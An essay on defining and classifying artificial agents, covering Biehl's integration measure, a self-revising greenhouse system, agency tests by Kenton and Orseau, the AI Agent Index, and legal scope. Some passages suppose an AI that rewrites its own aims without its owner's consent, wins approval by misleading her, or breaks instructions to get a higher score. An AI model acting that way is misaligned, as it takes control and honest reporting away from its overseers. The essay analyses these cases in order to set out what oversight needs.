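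A glider shows why the usual way of modelling agents is too restrictive for Biehl's purpose. In that model, certain variables always belong to the agent and the rest to its environment. But a glider occupies different cells as it moves, so no fixed set of cells is the glider. He proposes instead that an entity is a pattern spread over space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. For a pattern x divided into parts x₁, …, xₙ, he compares the probability of the whole with what it would be if the parts were independent:

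log₂ [p(x) / (p(x₁) × … × p(xₙ))].

He calculates this for every way of dividing the pattern, and the pattern counts as an entity if the lowest result is greater than zero. Suppose that two fair coins always land the same way up. The probability of two heads is 1/2, while two independent coins would give 1/4, so the result is log₂ 2 = 1, and the pair of heads is an entity. If a third, independent coin also lands heads, dividing the pattern into the pair and the third coin gives log₂ 1 = 0, so the three heads are not an entity.

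Two coins meet the condition, though nobody would call them an agent, and Biehl notes that soap bubbles meet it too. His working definition also requires an agent to perceive, to act and to be directed at goals. He proposes formal definitions of perception and action but not of goal-directedness, so his definition is incomplete by his own account. It doesn't restrict where the goals come from, so it is more permissive than Barandiaran and colleagues' account. But it comes closer than theirs to an ideal they describe, a definition that we could apply almost automatically to a model without knowing what its variables represent.

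Biehl still has to choose the variables and the measure of integration, so he doesn't entirely escape the argument from frames. But he suggests a way to test these choices. If we could model beakers of chemicals in enough detail, a successful definition would predict the conditions in which a bacterium emerges. A frame that led to such predictions would not be arbitrary, although we would need to agree beforehand that bacteria are agents.

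### Three systems for a greenhouse

A system that runs a greenhouse could have a fixed objective, with a reward equal to the value of the ripe tomatoes minus the cost of water and heating. It may learn to open the vents earlier or to water at night, which changes its policy but not its reward function.

Another system comes with three reward functions, for growing tomatoes, keeping orchids and storing rare seeds. On its first day it examines the building and the local climate, loads the function that suits them, and uses that function until somebody switches the system off. Piltdown Man lives in the same way. If the system has loaded the tomato function, it will go on growing tomatoes even if people stop buying them.

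The last system also starts by growing tomatoes. After two dry summers it concludes that the crop wastes water, considers what else it could do with the building, and turns it into a refuge for insects. It now judges its work by how many species breed there, a number that had no place in its old reward function. If it can keep making such changes, it resembles a serial hyperspecializer. We can write its reward function at time t as Rₜ, its record of what has happened as hₜ, and the rule by which it revises its aims as U:

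Rₜ₊₁ = U(Rₜ, hₜ).

An engineer could say that these designs are less different than they look. The system with three roles can have a single reward function that values tomatoes in one kind of building and orchids in another. We can also treat the reviser's current reward function as part of the state, so that U becomes part of the rule by which states change. The reviser is then a fixed piece of software like the others.

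But a fixed piece of software need not have a fixed objective in any informative sense. Saying that the reviser's objective is to do whatever its software makes it do is uninformative, because the same could be said of every system. Ascribing a fixed objective to the reviser would be informative if U always chose the aim that was likely to please the greenhouse's owner most. But then protecting insects would be another way to please the owner, and the reviser would just be a fixed-objective system with a less obvious objective. A true reviser must also be able to question the standards by which it chooses new aims, though it would still need some counterpart of boredom or frustration as a sign that things are going badly.

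### Where language models fall

An agent based on a large language model doesn't fit neatly into any of these designs. Its developers train a network to predict text and then usually train it further with rewards. A user then gives it a task in ordinary language, and the reward function normally plays no part while it works. We call the reward its objective when we describe its training, and the user's task its objective when we describe its work, so it is a good example for the argument from frames. While it works, it most resembles the greenhouse system that loads a role, except that nobody has to write the roles in advance, and the same model can review a contract and then plan a holiday.

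van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, propose a test that doesn't require an agent to be alive or conscious. An agent's goals and actions must always depend on what it has learned and done as an individual, on the range of things it can do, and on its environment, and they must affect these in turn. A laboratory that designs and runs its own experiments can keep going without human help, but people still decide what it is for. What an agent does, in contrast, has to be authentic, meaning that it comes from that agent's own history. They concluded that the best language models of the time weren't agents yet, but thought that developers might create one by combining existing designs for memory with tools for planning and doing research.

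That verdict doesn't settle where the systems of 2026 fall, since developers have given newer models longer memories and let them work for much longer on their own. To place one of these systems with the greenhouse reviser, we would need evidence that it had changed what it counts as success. Much of the apparent evidence has other explanations. An agent that divides a task into parts sets itself new goals, but they all serve the old one. If it breaks its instructions to get a higher score, it may be pursuing a fixed objective that its designers described badly. If it announces a new purpose, it may be playing a role that the conversation suggested. A more convincing sign would be a change of aim that lasts across tasks, doesn't serve the previous aim, and results from the system's own experience rather than from retraining or a new instruction. Whether any current system meets this standard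 is an open empirical question.

### What a specification needs

Probably no single form of objective defines all agents. The three greenhouse systems support this conclusion without relying on Walden's view that agency has no fixed nature, or an unsettled one. If all three are agents, an agent's objective may be fixed, chosen from a list or open to revision. Someone who follows Barandiaran and colleagues will deny that the first two are agents, but is unlikely to claim that every agent must have a particular reward function. The conclusion is also compatible with agency having a definite nature. Kelley's theory, on which agents control their own movements, requires agents to have aims but does not specify their form.

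A more useful suggestion is to specify how a self-revising system's aims may change and who has a say in this. An engineer who specifies only R₀, the system's first reward function, has described its behavior until the first revision. The system will have some revision rule U whether or not she thought about it. She therefore needs to decide which aims can change, what evidence can prompt a change, whether a person must approve it, and whether the system may alter U.

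This follows from what a self-revising system is, and would hold even if constitutivists were right about agency. Walden's account adds a reason to consider other people, because he holds that many roles depend on their recognition. The greenhouse would not become a teaching garden if no school ever sent a class. But recognition differs from permission, since visitors may accept the greenhouse as an insect refuge even though its owner never agreed to the change. A system that needs the owner's approval might also get it by misleading her, as the con man gets recognition from his patients, so the rule also has to cover what she must know when she approves.

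The remaining suggestion is that constraints on a system need not come from a definition of agency. Engineers already set constraints without one, either by removing an action from A or by giving each action a cost C(s, a) and looking for the policy that maximizes J(π) while keeping the expected total cost below some limit d. The greenhouse's water use could be limited because other people need the water, whether or not anyone considered the greenhouse an agent.

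Constitutivists could reply that their kind of norm would be especially valuable for a system that revises itself. If a norm were part of being an agent, no agent could revise it away, whereas a self-revising system might drop a limit that its designer had added. That would be a considerable advantage, but the arguments for such a norm are incomplete, so an engineer would be unwise to depend on one. Even a sound argument might not protect anyone, because an agent can be subject to a norm and still violate it. It is safer to use a limit that the system has no means of changing, such as a valve that only the water company can open.

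An engineer can specify an artificial system exactly, down to the last line of software, whether or not agency has a fixed nature, just as a composer can write an exact score without a definition of music. The open-endedness of agency therefore does not make artificial agents impossible to specify. The philosophical question becomes relevant only when someone argues that the system will behave in a certain way, or that a norm applies to it, because it is an agent.

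Still, an engineer may specify a mechanism exactly and know little about the system's aims. She can list every number in a trained network without being able to tell from them what it will pursue. A self-revising system's aims may also depend on events that haven't happened yet, so she can know exactly what U is and still have to wait to find out whether the greenhouse will be full of tomatoes or beetles in ten years.

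### Can anyone list an agent's possible actions?

Every specification in the standard form includes A, the set of possible actions. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that no such list exists for a living thing. They are interested in affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an environment presents to a creature with goals. A step affords climbing, for example. Their main illustration is an engine block, which someone made to drive a car, but which could also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. The argument is roughly this:

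1. What an object can be used for depends on a creature's goals, abilities and surroundings, which keep changing one another.
2. So nobody can list all the uses in advance, and nobody can deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can only deduce consequences from the categories that its designers gave it, explicitly or implicitly.
4. So an algorithm can't discover really new uses, although organisms can.

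They conclude that no algorithm can do everything organisms do, and that artificial general intelligence is impossible as long as AI research relies on algorithms. They apply this to robots as well. A robot trying to open a coconut might bump into the engine block and record that it is hard and sharp, but it wouldn't identify these as the properties to look for. If cracking the nut takes several steps, and no single step shows progress, they think the robot could succeed only by luck.

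One reply is that a list of movements can be complete even when a list of uses is not. A robot with ten motor commands and twenty steps in which to use them has 10²⁰ possible sequences, and an engineer can specify all of them by naming the ten commands. Some of these sequences may crack a coconut, even if the engineer never considered that use. The set A in a specification usually contains such commands, so the second step of the argument doesn't show that A is incomplete. Roli and colleagues would answer that this only recombines given elements, as a child does with Lego bricks, whereas people can also cut the bricks up and tape them together. But people also cut and tape with a limited set of muscles. The difficult part is finding a useful sequence among so many, and the argument would have to show that organisms do this in a way no algorithm could copy.

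They anticipate an objection from machine learning, where networks find patterns that no designer listed. They reply that the training data and the evaluation function have already fixed the system's categories implicitly, and that surprising behaviour, such as a brilliant chess move, may only exceed what we can work out ourselves. This reply protects the argument, but if any use that a machine discovers was implicit in its design, no discovery could ever count against the third step. A critic could equally say that every use a crow discovers was implicit in its brain and experience.

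Roli and colleagues also claim that an AI system performs no actions that come from the "historicity of internal organization", because its inputs entirely determine its outputs. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, replies that language models have plenty of such history in their trained weights and in the text they are currently processing. That is a fair answer if the phrase just means memory. But Roli and colleagues mean an organization that continually rebuilds itself, as a cell does, and stored weights don't do that. Roli and colleagues would still have to explain why a system must rebuild itself to find a new use for an engine block.

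In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) responds to a related argument in a book by Landgrebe and Smith, who claim that nobody can perfectly model the human mind and brain. He thinks they show only that such a model is impossible in practice with present mathematical techniques, not that it is logically impossible. His distinction doesn't refute Roli and colleagues, who intend their conclusion to cover every algorithm. It does suggest a weaker version of their argument that is easier to defend, namely that nobody now knows how to write down categories rich enough for everything an organism might do.

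Jaeger has since put more weight on goals than on lists. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that living systems set their own goals while algorithms don't. In the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), he says that organisms, unlike AI, can judge which problems are worth solving. This distinction is better because it doesn't depend on whether anyone can list the uses of an engine block. It also gives agents a positive feature in common, so it doesn't support the view that agency must lack a fixed nature. The greenhouse reviser, which decides that growing tomatoes is no longer worth the water, would test this distinction. Jaeger would have to say either that nobody can build it or that its decision is not a real judgment.

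## Classifying artificial agents

An engineer can build the greenhouse system without deciding whether it is an agent, but someone who keeps a public register of AI agents or drafts a law about them has to decide which systems to include. One option is a yes-or-no test, which counts a system as an agent if and only if it meets a chosen condition. Another is a threshold on a cluster of features, which sets how many of the features a system must have and to what degree. A third is a graded profile, which rates the system on several scales and doesn't have to classify it as an agent or a non-agent.

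### Would it adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a yes-or-no test, under which a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm qualifies because it would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't adjust if someone widened the pipe.

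Their main illustration is a mouse on the middle square of three. It can go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slides the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the right only one time in ten. The two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. It should also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way.

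To turn this into a procedure, Kenton and colleagues pair every variable, such as the mouse's position, with a second one that records the rule by which the first depends on its causes. The experimenter changes one rule at a time and watches which others change. The mouse's choice is a decision because its rule changes when other rules do. The cheese is the objective because the mouse responds to changes in the cheese's location even when getting the cheese has no further effects. The mouse's position isn't an objective, because the mouse stops responding to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.

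If someone rewires a heater to cool the room, its thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat fails the test. But the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its designers together pass. In reinforcement learning, the training process likewise passes, while the finished policy, which no longer changes, generally fails. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, since simple systems get much of their direction from whatever created them. As Abel and colleagues would expect, it also means that anyone applying the test must first decide whether to include the creation process.

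### Which description predicts better?

Four years earlier, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had compared two ways of describing a system. They took the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that we predict some things from their physical workings and others by treating them as if they had beliefs and desires. A "device" description maps inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" description names a goal and assumes that the system pursues it fairly well. Let D be the probability that the device descriptions, taken together, give to what the system did, and let G be the corresponding figure for the agent descriptions. If we begin with no preference between the two, then by Bayes's theorem

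P(agent) = G / (G + D).

If G is 0.02 and D is 0.005, for example, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.8. This probability measures an observer's confidence that the system is an agent, not the degree to which it is one, and an observer with different background assumptions could arrive at another number.

Orseau and colleagues tried this method on a triangle moving around a small grid that contained four coloured balloons. A device description specified the triangle's next move for each combination of its last move and what was in front of it, which allows more than 10¹⁴ different devices. There were only four goals, one for each balloon. The triangle could switch from one balloon to another and still be classified as an agent, as long as it didn't do so often. A serial hyperspecializer might therefore also be classified as an agent if she didn't change careers too often, though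 the method would need a much longer list of goals.

The method favours the device description for a falling stone, since its path is easier to predict from Newtonian physics than from a desire to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, contains a network that picks strong moves without looking ahead. Describing this network as a device takes an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short, so the method strongly favours the agent description. But a network of this kind no longer adapts once it is trained, so it would generally fail the test in *Discovering Agents*.

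Kenton and colleagues made two objections to the earlier method. First, if a system can do only a few things, its behaviour is already so simple to describe that mentioning a goal can't make the description simpler. Second, because the method is based only on a system's actual behaviour, it may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. The second objection is more important, since a system can do the right thing by accident.

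Work since these two methods has gone in several directions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no matter, and measures it by how well we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given goal with some level of competence. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) denies that any such measure is objective, because it measures only how well a formal model fits the system. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) examines what happens inside the system, because behaviour can hide a capacity, as when the best poker player loses through bad luck. A necessary condition can only rule systems out. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) addresses groups, which were a problem for Kenton and colleagues because their procedure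 wrongly attributes all the decisions to one agent when a person and a robot share a single objective.

Other yes-or-no tests use quite different conditions, so having a precise test doesn't settle which test to use. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to compare possible actions, and reliably take the best one. They don't claim that this is the only correct notion of agency. Their test excludes the thermostat, which Russell and Norvig's textbook classes as a simple reflex agent. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, shows that a highly capable language model may be an agent if agency requires only representations, motivations and the capacity to act on them, but not if it requires making decisions in accordance with one's own desires.

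### Four scales

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) survey seven definitions from computer science and draw four dimensions from them, rather than choosing one condition. They rate each dimension from 0 to 5 and give four examples.

| Dimension | What it measures | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo self-driving car |
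|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How far the system can act without outside direction or control | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Efficacy | How much it can affect its surroundings, and how consequential they are | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Goal complexity | How far it can pursue goals that involve long sequences of steps or many subgoals | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Generality | How wide a range of tasks it can perform | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

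AlphaGo gets a 3 for autonomy because it plays without help, although people have to start and end the game. It gets only a 1 for efficacy because it can affect only a simulated board. ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher on efficacy because its answers can influence what people do. The two language models rated are old by the standards of 2026. The ratings apply to whole systems, so adding tools to a model can change its profile.

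The Waymo car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality, so we can't say which is more of an agent unless we decide how much each dimension matters. Which systems count as agents at all also depends on where we set the threshold. Suppose an agent must score at least 3 on a minimum number of the four dimensions. If the minimum is two, everything in the table except AlphaGo is an agent. If it is three, ChatGPT-3.5 is also excluded, and if it is four, so is the car. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose no such cut-off, and the ratings give us no basis for choosing one.

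Their scheme does set a yes-or-no minimum, since they hold that something with no goal, or no way of influencing its environment, is not an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly lists five elements that every agent needs, at least in part, and allows for degrees of agency above that minimum. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) sets a higher minimum. It requires an agent to have a lasting effect on its environment, keep track of that environment between interactions, and pursue goals through multi-step planning. It also calls for goals that adapt to circumstances, which seems to exclude the greenhouse system with a fixed reward.

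### The AI Agent Index and an official description

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, had to decide which products to document. They deliberately avoided defining "agent" and set minimum levels on four features instead:

- autonomy, so that the system does most of a task independently, though it may still need a person for critical decisions;
- goal complexity, which in practice means that it can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own without step-by-step instructions;
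- interaction with its environment, including the ability to choose tools and to change things on a computer, not merely to converse;
- generality, so that it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

This is a threshold on a cluster, and it is as strict as possible because a system has to reach the minimum on all four. If one or two were enough, the products in the Index might have had much less in common.

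A product also had to be influential, which meant that enough people searched for it, its developer was worth at least a billion dollars, or its developer had joined certain industry bodies or safety commitments. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skill, and suitable for general tasks. Staufer and colleagues selected 30 of 95 candidates. They included Claude Code, which is marketed for programming but can do other work through code, and excluded tools that only help with coding. These criteria select agents worth documenting, and a company's market value has nothing to do with whether its product can act. A system's absence from the Index therefore doesn't show that it isn't an agent.

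The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), also drew on four characteristics without proposing a definition, but the researchers could, at their discretion, include a system that didn't strictly fit, much as people extend the word "game" to a new activity. The later edition's criteria are firmer but somewhat less flexible.

Official language can be much less precise. In February 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency, began an initiative on standards for agents, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes its subject as "agents capable of autonomous actions". If this description were used as a formal definition, it would be a yes-or-no test with one condition, and the result would depend almost entirely on what "autonomous" means. A law with penalties would need a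 more exact definition, but an initiative meant to foster industry-led standards may not, since a company can adopt a useful security standard whether or not its product is strictly an agent.

### Three systems compared

The table covers an ordinary thermostat, a chatbot without tools, and a coding agent that can edit files and run commands. Only the thermostat's results in the first two rows come from the researchers. The rest are inferences from the published criteria, with ChatGPT-3.5's ratings used for the chatbot and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's for the coding agent.

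| Method | Thermostat | Chatbot without tools | Coding agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues | Not alone, but yes with its designers | Yes, if adapting within a conversation counts | Yes, if adapting within a task counts |
| Comparison of descriptions by Orseau and colleagues | Borderline | Probably, though its goal is vague | Very probably |
| Agency criteria of Staufer and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
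| NIST description, used as a test | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Profile of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality) | 1, 3, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 4, 3 |

The coding agent is the easiest case, but whether it passes the adaptation test is open to dispute. Its network's weights don't change while it works, so on a strict reading it is a finished policy and fails. But if a command stops working and the agent reads the error message, it will probably try another. Kenton and colleagues count human beings as agents partly because we adapt when someone tells us that our actions will have different consequences. It would be odd to count this as adaptation in humans but not in a language model.

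The same reasoning applies to the chatbot. If you mention that the answer is for your grandmother, who knows only Portuguese, it will write in Portuguese, because an English answer would no longer have the intended effect. The methods classify the chatbot differently mainly because they differ on whether influencing a reader counts as acting. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it some credit for effects it has through people, while Staufer and colleagues exclude systems that only converse. But a doctor who gives advice over the telephone is certainly acting, even if the patient has to do everything else. The exclusion makes better sense as a judgment about risk. Staufer and colleagues point out that chatbots often do harm when a user acts on their output, whereas a system with tools can do harm directly.

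The thermostat's profile is more surprising. It does only one simple thing, but because it has a small effect on the physical world, it scores 3 for efficacy, higher than ChatGPT-3.5 and equal to Claude with tools. It also has a goal of the simplest kind, so it meets both minimum conditions for being an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel could reply that their subject is systems that act in increasingly complex ways across several domains, which a thermostat does not do. They also offer the efficacy scale only as a rough guide. Still, anyone who used the scale alone to decide which systems to regulate would give thermostats priority over ChatGPT-3.5.

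### What each view of agency recommends

None of these researchers derives a method from the philosophical positions in this debate, so the recommendations here are inferences.

If agency has a definite nature, there is a fact about whether a system is an agent, and we should look for a single test that detects it. The test needn't be simple. Kelley's theory, for instance, would require us to find out whether a system controls its own movements, which we can't easily observe. Until we had such a test, we might have to rely on a cluster of signs, as a doctor diagnoses an infection from a fever and a rash before the blood test comes back. But we would want to know how reliable the signs were, and we would drop them once we had a better test.

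If agents are linked only by family resemblance, there is no defining property for a test to detect. The best description available is then a cluster or profile of features, and we have to choose the cut-off to suit our purposes. The claim that agency must lack a fixed nature leads to similar advice, but also gives us reason not to treat any cluster as permanent.

If agency is an essentially contested kind, reasonable people will keep disagreeing about its boundary, so anyone classifying agents should state what their criteria are for and provide a way to revise them. Some researchers already do part of this. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) counts a system as "agentic" only if it is publicly available, among other conditions, partly because nobody can rigorously analyse a product whose details are secret. Public availability can't be part of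 what agency is, but it is a sensible condition for that study. Staufer and colleagues state their purpose, substantially revised the criteria of the first edition, and accept corrections through a form. People can use the form to report a missing product, but it is not yet a procedure for challenging the criteria. On Walden's view, people with rival conceptions of agency should be able to challenge them, including people who don't build these systems.

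Inferring a theory of agency from these practices would be a mistake. The Index's criteria may have changed simply because the products did, which could happen even if agency had a definite nature.

Profiles are even weaker evidence, because they fit every view. Someone who thinks agency has a definite nature can say that the scales measure how agents differ once they have that nature. A family-resemblance theorist can say that the scales record overlapping similarities, and someone who thinks agency is contested can say that people will go on arguing about how to weigh them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their four dimensions "core constitutive properties", which sounds as if agency has a definite nature, but the profiles would be just as useful without that description. They also acknowledge that generality isn't an explicit part of every definition they survey.

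### Can developers define their way out of a rule?

If the criteria for agency are open to dispute, a company might claim that its product isn't an agent and that a law about agents doesn't apply to it. However, legislators can define what a law covers without settling what agency is. The European Union's 2001 directive on jam treats carrots as fruit, so it applies to carrot jam even though a carrot is a root. Similarly, a law could cover any software that can spend money or alter other people's files without a person approving each step, whatever its developer calls it.

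Stipulating the scope also avoids confusion between lawyers and computer scientists. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) both warn that the two professions use "agent" differently. In law, an agent acts for someone else, the principal, and extends that person's legal personality. A statute that left the word undefined would invite arguments about which meaning applied.

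A law's scope can stay fixed while philosophers continue to disagree about what counts as an agent. Legislators may decide to review the scope every two years, but developers must follow the current law until it changes. A court or regulator decides disputes about particular products, and the philosophical disagreement gives the developer no special authority.

A harder problem is that companies can redesign their products to fall just outside a stipulated scope. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design choice, since developers can decide how much to involve the user without changing what the system is capable of. If a law borrowed the Index's figure of three tool calls, a developer could make the system stop after two and wait for the user to press "continue". The pause would make the system less dangerous only if users checked its work before pressing the button. Discovering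 the true nature of agency wouldn't solve this, because a company could still build something that narrowly lacked that nature and did the same damage. Legislators would do better to define the scope by what a system can do and how people actually use it, and to revise it when they find a loophole.

A stipulated scope can settle who has to register a system, test it or pay for the harm it causes, but it can't make the system morally responsible. Dai points out that even philosophers with an undemanding notion of agency require more for responsibility. An agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and have enough control to act on its judgment. A legislature can therefore call a coding agent an "agent" and still make the company that built it pay for any harm.
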